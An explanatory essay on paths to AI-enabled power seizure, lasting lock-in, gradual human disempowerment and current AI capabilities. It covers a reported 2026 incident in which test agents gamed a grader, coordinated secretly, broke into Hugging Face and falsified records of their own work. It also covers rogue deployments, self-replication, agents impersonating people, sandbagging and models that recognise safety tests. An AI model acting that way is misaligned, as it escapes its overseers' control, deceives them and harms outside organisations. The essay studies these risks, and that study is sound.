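A coup normally needs many people, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

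*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, which would pass every safety test and then turn on the government that had armed them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design to overpower everyone else.

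A coup by a head of state might go like this:

1. The army and civil service hand more and more work to AI, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed.
2. The leader arranges for the systems to take orders from him personally.
3. He orders them to do something illegal, such as ignoring an election result.
4. They obey, and too few people remain in important posts to stop them.
5. AI watches the population, and drones or robots break up protests while they are still small.

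The first step doesn't require a conspiracy, and most of the people involved might support it. The second step is the best place to stop a coup. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, outside auditors could check it for secret loyalties, and a government could buy its systems from several independent suppliers. An AI that refused illegal orders might even be a better safeguard than a soldier because it has no family to threaten, but a leader who controlled its training could remove the refusal.

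Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists the seizure of power as one of five dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines a "country" of 50 million geniuses appearing in a data centre around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as people. He asks whether a dictator or rogue company that controlled them could dominate the world. He thinks such AI could be only a year or two away, but that it could also take much longer.

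Solving misalignment would not remove the danger he asks about, because that danger would come from AI that did exactly what its owner wanted. But besides the AI's advice, the owner would need machines and weapons, as would an AI system trying to take over by itself.

The plotters would also run the risk that a misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust AI to take power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. A lasting human dictatorship therefore needs AI that can be relied on to hand over the power it takes.

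### Keeping power after the founder dies

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether a totalitarian government could last. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but according to Caplan they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. The rest was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A regime that cared only about survival could therefore kill far fewer people, and might face less resistance as a result.

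*Stable totalitarianism* notes that most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of their fall. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes had to be so short-lived or were just unlucky. He thinks succession matters most, because a regime lasts only if its future leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must either let those future leaders learn from them, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall behind. So Caplan most fears technology that solves the succession problem, and political movement towards a world government, which would leave no outside example to learn from.

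In another passage, quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He admits that this involves guesswork. Spread evenly over the thousand years in which such a government could emerge, that is about one chance in 2,000 per decade. The next decade could be much more dangerous than average if AI develops quickly, and Caplan made his estimate long before today's AI existed. His estimate also includes regimes that last a thousand years but eventually fall, so it doesn't measure the chance of permanent disempowerment.

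Later generations of dictators are also usually much milder than the founders. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that this is because revolutions bring bloodthirsty believers to power, while established regimes attract cautious opportunists. AI could prevent this softening by continuing to enforce the founder's aims after his death.

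Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly, and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer.

Preserving the text of those goals would be easy. Suppose each stored bit, a single 0 or 1, has a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of flipping by accident in a year. A single copy would more likely than not flip at some point within a million years. But suppose the regime keeps three copies and checks them every year, correcting any copy that disagrees with the other two. An error then gets through only if at least two copies flip in the same year:

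3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a trillion

Over a million years, that comes to about three chances in a million for each bit, and five copies would reduce the chance to about one in 100 billion. The calculation assumes the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a saboteur who can change them all.

Interpreting orders is much harder. An order to keep the party in power doesn't specify who counts as the party five hundred years later. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI that understood the founders' aims to apply them to new cases. Building such an AI requires far more control over its goals than anyone has now. Amodei describes training an AI as closer to growing something than to building it, and developers still find behaviour they did not intend. An AI that never changed its interpretation might also handle surprises badly, but if it could adapt, it might slowly drift away from what the founders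 wanted.

### What could still bring it down

AI surveillance would help a regime find its opponents, but a regime also needs people willing to act against them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people, and roughly twice as many informers. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance alone would probably not have saved the government, but machines that would fire on command might have.

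Foreign rivals could still defeat such a regime, as the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. Nuclear weapons make this less likely, because they deter invasion of tyrannies as well as democracies. North Korea has nuclear weapons, has existed since 1948, and has twice passed power from father to son. It also depends heavily on China, so it is a better example of a regime surviving its founder than of one surviving without outside support.

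A regime would not need to rule the whole world if every major country had a similar one. The leaders might prefer to leave each other alone, but they would still compete, and any of them might make a mistake or start a war. The chance that all the regimes last is also lower than the chance that any particular one does, unless each one's survival depends on the others'.

A regime that still needed human workers to repair its machines could also end through physical decay, because the workers could strike or damage the equipment. Self-sufficient AI would remove this weakness.

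None of these dangers is certain to end an AI-run dictatorship, but together they make it very hard to show that one would last forever. The case for one lasting several centuries is much stronger, because AI could plausibly deal with succession and disobedience, two of the main reasons past regimes failed.

### How people could stop mattering

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to disempowerment in which nobody plans to take power and no AI system needs to seek it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to keep them going, and that AI could end this dependence.

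They use coffee as an example. A person in a rich country can buy a cup because farmers, drivers, baristas and many others worked to supply it, mostly for their own benefit. The customer can pay for it because somebody wants the customer's work too. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
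|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages as consumers | AI does the work, wages shrink, and firms earn less by serving ordinary people |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do the administration and policing |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI creates and spreads ideas, including harmful ones that no longer need human followers |

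In the economy, the process starts with ordinary competition. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat one that waits for managers to check every decision. Firms and students then stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people even less useful. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers might therefore see little reason to worry until they were about to lose most of their bargaining power.

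For states, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue. Their governments need less tax from citizens and often listen to them less, and use the oil money to keep soldiers and powerful families loyal. A government that lived on AI profits might behave similarly. Norway is an important exception, because it has earned enormous sums from oil and remained one of the world's strongest democracies. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

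Their cultural argument is more speculative. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later AI systems learned from the text. With a little prompting, other companies' models could then behave like Sydney. The episode shows that AI can help a pattern of behaviour spread, though people did most of the sharing and the harm was small.

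Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Some invented numbers show how one could turn into the other. If the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 20%, people have twice as much to spend as before:

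10 × 0.2 = 2

But AI systems also need land and energy. If their demand makes food and housing five times as expensive, people whose incomes have doubled can buy only 40% as much of them as before.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler version of this path, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to survive. Much of the protection it proposes would come late, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A guaranteed income could meet those needs, but it would not restore people's influence.

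Kulveit and colleagues add that a guaranteed income could make the political problem worse. People who once paid for the state would depend on it, which would weaken their influence over the government and increase its power over them. They call this shifting the burden. This risk is a good reason to give people shares in AI companies or a legally protected fund, which a government would find harder to take away than a monthly payment.

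### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Slow routes don't fit well with the usual picture of an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites Toby Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, not a series of smaller ones whose harm adds up. Kasirzadeh calls the idea that AI would cause such an event the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

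In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes a scenario in which AI assistants manipulate people, attacks on computer systems and biological threats become more common, surveillance destroys trust, the economy becomes unstable, and people lose their rights. These problems reinforce one another, so a society that could have coped with any one of them might fall apart after a fairly modest shock.

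Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe gradual processes, but they predict different endings. Kasirzadeh's ends with society breaking down, whereas in Kulveit's the economy may be growing and the government may be efficient, but both have little incentive to serve people.

A breakdown would be easier to notice but harder to make permanent. Weak institutions could explain why a small shock did so much damage, but not why millions or billions of survivors could never rebuild. People who survived a nuclear famine could probably restore at least a farming society, and people whose banks and governments had failed would start with far more. The accumulative hypothesis therefore explains how a global catastrophe could begin more convincingly than how it could become existential.

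### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts treat people as passive, because they describe feedback that increases the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

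People would fight back, but they might lose. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and factories kept the machines. Striking Hollywood writers won restrictions on AI partly because the studios still needed them. Strikes will become weaker if AI can do the strikers' jobs, so resistance has the best chance of working early. Having some countries be more careful with AI helps most if those countries can stay competitive. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push all countries towards handing more decisions to AI.

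A more basic objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. AI systems can't vote, and a company's owners can replace its managers. If AI made capital extremely productive, people with shares could be richer than ever without working.

This protects owners much better than everyone else. The poorest half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth, so if wages disappeared, they would depend on what owners and governments chose to give them. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that legal control would continue to give people actual control. A politician may have the right to reject an AI's advice but be unable to understand the law it has drafted or find a person who could write another. Voters in democracies can still decide how widely to share AI's profits, and they would be wise to do so while governments still depend on them.

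AI could also help people defend their interests. Everyone could have an AI advocate to read contracts, check what officials are doing and explain how a new law would affect them. This would address much of the worry that an AI-run economy would be too fast and complicated for people to follow. But rich companies might have better advocates, and people would need a way to check that their own advocate was working for them. Advocates also can't replace bargaining power. A lawyer is useful because the court has to listen, and AI advocates would help only if governments and companies still had to listen to people.

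These objections don't rule out gradual disempowerment, but they show that it would require people to fail repeatedly, over many years, to use power they still have. This makes it less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Societies have often limited harmful industries without a complete plan, by making one correction after another.

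### How long counts as permanent

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his discussion of this kind of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no detailed technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, showing that advanced AI could make lock-in possible without showing that it is likely.

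Writers also use "lock-in" in different senses. One definition in *What is lock-in?* requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. Riedel's stricter definition requires a world order with a single AI decision-maker at the top, whose values don't change. A five-hundred-year dictatorship might meet the first definition and would be one of the worst things ever to happen, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe because people could still recover afterwards.

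We can't estimate *h* for an AI-run regime from the history of empires. Every empire before the modern age has ended, but they all depended on people who aged, disagreed and disobeyed.

A permanent, worldwide tyranny seems to deserve the word "existential" because it would destroy most of what people could have achieved, even if a few rulers remained free. Some critics would say the word doesn't fit any outcome that leaves billions of people alive. Applying it to comfortable powerlessness is more doubtful, since most individuals have almost no influence over civilization today and some might happily let a wise AI run everything. Such a future might not be a catastrophe if what matters is how well people's lives go, but it would be one, however pleasant, if what matters is humanity's ability to choose its own future, because that ability would be lost for good.

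### How much could happen by 2036

| Step | By about 2036 |
|---|---|
| A government monitors most of its people's communications and movements | Feasible, and some governments already do much of this |
| AI does most of a state's office work | Plausible |
| Machines replace most soldiers and police | Possible in a leading country if robots and drones improve quickly |
| A small group uses AI to seize one powerful country | Plausible |
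| One regime, or several similar ones, controls every major country | Unlikely |
| AI reliably preserves a founder's aims | Unproven, and impossible to test over centuries |
| Most people's work loses its economic value | Unlikely worldwide |

A coup in one powerful country is the most worrying of these steps, because it could happen quickly and would not require AI to replace the whole workforce. The coup's leader would need to control the security forces and enough of the government to keep the country running. He could still depend on farmers, miners and engineers, as earlier dictators did, while using AI to stop them from organizing.

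Gradual disempowerment would probably take longer. Labour's share of American income has stayed roughly steady for a century, and it would have to drop by five percentage points a year to fall from 60% to 10% by 2036. Other countries would also have to lose control, and the political effects would take time to follow.

People could still make choices before 2036 that are very hard to undo, such as letting an army become unable to fight without AI from a single supplier. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, and how much popular culture people create themselves. A government could also test its independence directly by running an important department without AI for a week.

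## How near present systems are to the required capabilities

By late 2026 AI agents could do software work that takes an expert days, and some had hacked into real organizations without being told to. A takeover would require much more. AI systems would have to pursue one aim for months or years, beat defenders who were looking for them, win people over, coordinate with each other, and keep operating after people tried to shut them down. The evidence for these abilities is uneven, and most of it comes from computer tests in which nobody opposes the AI.

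### Long tasks without help

METR measures how much an AI agent can do alone by the length of the tasks it can finish. If an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their times, then runs each agent six times on every task. It fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly of this form:

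P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls.

In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that agents could complete tasks that would take human experts days (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

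The rate of improvement matters as much as the current level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that METR's results imply time horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an older rate of one doubling every seven months for the years since 2019. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, so AI would get there in late 2028 at the recent rate or around the middle of 2030 at the older one, both well before 2036.

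A takeover would differ from METR's tasks in more than length. Those tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. METR finds that agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the overall result, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Progress on paid freelance jobs has been very fast, but the best agents still fail at most of them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that these agents now do passable work on about a fifth of such jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier.

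Reliability is another problem. If an agent's odds of success fall in proportion to task length raised to the power 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under three hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about three minutes. An agent can usually retry a failed programming task, but a mistake while secretly moving money or weapons might alert people to what it is doing.

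### Attacks on computer networks

AISI uses a similar measure for hacking, but requires success 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. AISI limits how much computing a model can use on each task, so that results stay comparable. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, so these tests, like METR's, are now too easy to measure how good the best models are.

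AISI also has two "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company. A later version completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. According to a December headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI models had passed what was described as the hardest UK cybersecurity test.

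AISI's ranges are small networks with no active defences, and the attacker starts inside them. AISI says its results don't show how well AI would do against defended real-world systems. Defenders can use AI too, and they report big improvements in finding weaknesses before attackers do.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real company that developers use to store and share AI models, code and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Its investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

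OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a practice program through one particular weakness. In perhaps 30–40% of the exercises, this was impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in software that OpenAI used internally. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

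Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise without solving it. But they had read a paper about the exercises and expected an automated grader to check how they had got their answers, so they started several large projects to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's grader didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

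The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success, because the results would help the rest. Others recruited volunteers for these experiments and sometimes pressured them heavily.

Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% took part in it, although they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and wrong. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that decided not to join because it considered the activity malicious.

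Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the records METR examined contained commands that differed from what the agent had run. The tests were small, and in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the grader rather than people.

The attack ended with little resistance. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of them noticed that their access no longer worked, and either waited or told the others. But OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its own systems over the following week.

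METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents that often made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

### How much control people have lost

Five months before the intrusion, the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with support from about 30 countries, considered whether AI could escape human control. It concluded that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are getting better at working independently and completing long tasks, according to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and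 Safeguards* adds that the report found AI systems still make up information and write faulty code. These failures are dangerous for users, but they would also make it harder for AI to carry out a long plan against people.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a later official assessment from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reaches a more worrying conclusion. It presents a study of the Hugging Face incident by 40 experts convened by the United Nations. They define loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows this, and that all three were present in July.

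The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Bengio led both efforts, so their opinions are not completely independent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which appeared in July, treats assessing this risk as a research priority.

The intrusion shows that AI agents can attack a real organization without a malicious person directing them. Nobody gave them the goal of cheating, and their method went far beyond what a single faulty program could do. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and response all failed together. This illustrates why people can't assume that safeguards will fail independently.

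Claude models also got out of test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal and into the systems of outside organizations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The intrusion is much weaker evidence that AI could take lasting control. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and needed OpenAI to keep running them. Their goal was a better score on a test, so they had little reason to seek power after the test. They did no known physical harm, and Hugging Face could remove them by cancelling their access.

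The agents' coordination is also weak evidence about whether AI systems from different companies would side with one another against people, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model and the rest were another OpenAI model. But it does weaken the hope that copies of the same model would be too disorganized to cooperate.

Two AI safety specialists, Nick Moës and Adam Gleave, think the world has avoided a major catastrophe so far either by chance or because the systems had very narrow goals, according to El Cronista's *UN* report on a September conference. If narrow goals are the reason, similar agents with a more ambitious aim could do much more damage. The July agents also weren't trying to hide from people, so the ease of removing them is weak evidence that agents trying to hide would be easy to remove.

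Moody argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that calling agents "rogue" treats them too much like people. He is right that the word can mislead. METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which may not fully explain their behaviour. But Hugging Face's problem was the same whether or not the agents wanted anything in the human sense.

### Surviving a shutdown

To keep control, an AI system would have to go on running after people decided to stop it. It could copy itself to other computers, or hide inside the company that made it.

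UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes simplified tests of the individual skills needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and money. Models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but the 2025 models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The most advanced models also need many specialized chips, so a copy would have to steal or rent computing power in a data centre, where the owner might notice.

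Hiding inside an AI company may be easier, because the computing power is already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

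METR concluded that the AI systems it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it very hard to remove. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The exercise was not a strict audit, because the companies could remove private details and could withdraw without METR disclosing it.

The July agents found a limited way to continue a project after an agent's time ran out. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a new agent that had the same exercise and far more time left. The new agent took over the work and became the main organizer, but OpenAI was still supplying the computers.

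A hidden group of AI agents would become much more dangerous if it could tamper with the company's monitoring and influence the training of later models. People would then be paying for its computing power and improving its abilities. Nobody has shown that current agents could do this for long. Even if they could, they would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

### Persuasion

AI may already be better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a short conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study by researchers at AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

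An earlier UK AISI study in *Science* tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to about 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to each person helped much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Giving to a charity is very different from helping to overthrow a government. The people in these studies had agreed to take part and risked very little. An AI recruiting accomplices would also risk exposure with every person it approached, including those who refused.

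An AI might do better by pretending to be a person with an ordinary request. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a UK safety test in which agents took unauthorized actions online. Moody reports that they invented human identities to try to manipulate people. He also describes OpenAI agents that posed as the administrator of an old German-language wiki, which they were using as a message board. These incidents show that agents will sometimes impersonate people without being told to, but not that they could keep a large group of people loyal or deceived for years.

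### AI that speeds up AI research

All these gaps could close sooner if AI speeds up AI research. Better AI would do more of the research, which would produce still better AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the US Senate in September 2026 that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He guesses there is about a 50% chance that AI will do the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). People would then be like the board of directors of a company whose employees are all AIs, and would depend on AI to explain what was going on.

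The companies' own reports also suggest that AI is doing more of the work of AI development. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to rate this. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

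These figures measure how much of the work AI does, and not how much faster the research goes. Suppose researchers spend 40% of a project writing code and 60% choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the speed of the whole project rises by a factor of only about 1.6:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 10) ≈ 1.6

Even instant coding would make research only about 1.7 times as fast. For a much larger gain, AI would also have to choose better experiments or need fewer of them.

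The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which could be an early effect of AI helping with research, but companies also spent far more on computing and found new training methods in those years.

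Whether the process runs away depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose AI's research ability takes a year to double, and each later doubling takes a fixed proportion more or less time than the one before:

| Time for each doubling | Doublings within ten years |
|---|---|
| 30% shorter than the last | Unlimited on paper, all within about 3 years and 4 months |
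| Same as the last | 10 |
| 30% longer than the last | About 5 |

The scenario in the first row can't continue forever, because research would run into limits on chips, electricity and experiments. But it could produce enormous progress before then. Nobody yet has good enough evidence to say which row is closest to reality. The companies' figures make a strong feedback loop more plausible than it was a year earlier, but they don't show that one has started.

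The loop would speed up hacking and planning much more than the construction of factories and power stations, so AI might become able to take control years before it could survive without people.

### The remaining gaps

Tests can also make AI look safer than it is. Intelligibberish describes experiments in which some models deliberately did badly after learning that a high score might lead to restrictions. AIAIAI.FYI's December page includes a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly recognize safety tests and adapt their answers.

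| Capability | Present evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Long independent work | METR measures at least 16 hours on software tasks | Messy projects that last for months and face opposition |
| Attacks on networks | Models complete both UK AISI ranges, and agents broke into Hugging Face | Defeating prepared defenders and keeping access |
| Copying and survival | Good results on simplified tests; METR finds small hidden deployments plausible | Surviving a determined effort to remove every copy |
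| Persuasion | AI beats expert humans in short experiments | Getting people to take serious risks over long periods |
| Coordination | METR found about 1,200 agents sharing work | Cooperation between different companies' models on a lasting aim |
| AI research | AI writes most of the code at leading companies | Choosing the research and clearly speeding up the whole process |
| Biological weapons | AI helps beginners greatly with problems on a computer | Inventing and producing a pathogen that could kill everyone |
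| Physical work | Robots do narrow jobs in factories | Running and repairing a whole industrial chain without people |

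## Whether the argument needs a named mechanism, and what the estimates show

The argument from present AI to human extinction still has missing steps, and sceptics think it therefore gives no reason to believe its conclusion. People who expect AI to become far more capable than humans reply that nobody should expect to foresee those steps.

### The demand for a causal chain

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the sceptic Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, or it becomes like a religious one. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doesn't mind vague appeals to superintelligence in casual conversation, but he wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before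 anyone makes laws.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the details of the mechanism as irrelevant. He worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and develop its own weapons, or something better, rather than one that takes existing nuclear weapons.

People can know that one thing causes another without knowing how. In the 1950s doctors had good evidence from the records of thousands of smokers that smoking caused lung cancer, long before biologists could explain the mechanism. There are no such records for extinction by AI, so the argument depends much more on the mechanism.

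### Checkpoints on the way

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, say that one species has driven another to extinction in three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its climate or habitat. They argue that AI could do none of these by itself, because people supply its electricity and chips, it has no bodies to hunt with, and people decide how many data centres to build.

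To change this, people would have to automate the whole industrial chain behind AI or give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call these steps checkpoints, because people could notice each one and stop.

They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example also makes their conclusion less comforting, because the plants needed no plan or weapons. Their checkpoints apply only to AI acting on its own, not to people using it to kill.

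Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this reasoning into a formal argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons and losing the ability to shut it down.
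3. People can intervene at any checkpoint they reach.
4. People can therefore prevent the threat.

They quote a short version from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one." They also quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. Schmidt has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

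Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and hide copies of itself. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. They have more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would have to recognize the danger in time and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. (One of the paper's authors works for the institute.)

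Their case against the later checkpoints assumes much of what is in dispute. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at almost every kind of thinking, but that doesn't mean it could break into any system or obtain any material. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. Stuxnet still got in, so an attack on an isolated facility is possible if the attacker finds a human helper.

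The objection about agreement is stronger. The checkpoints argument shows at most that people *could* stop, but competing companies may not. Full automation would also arrive through thousands of ordinary investments, so people might not choose it at any single moment. Some people are trying to use the earliest checkpoint. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

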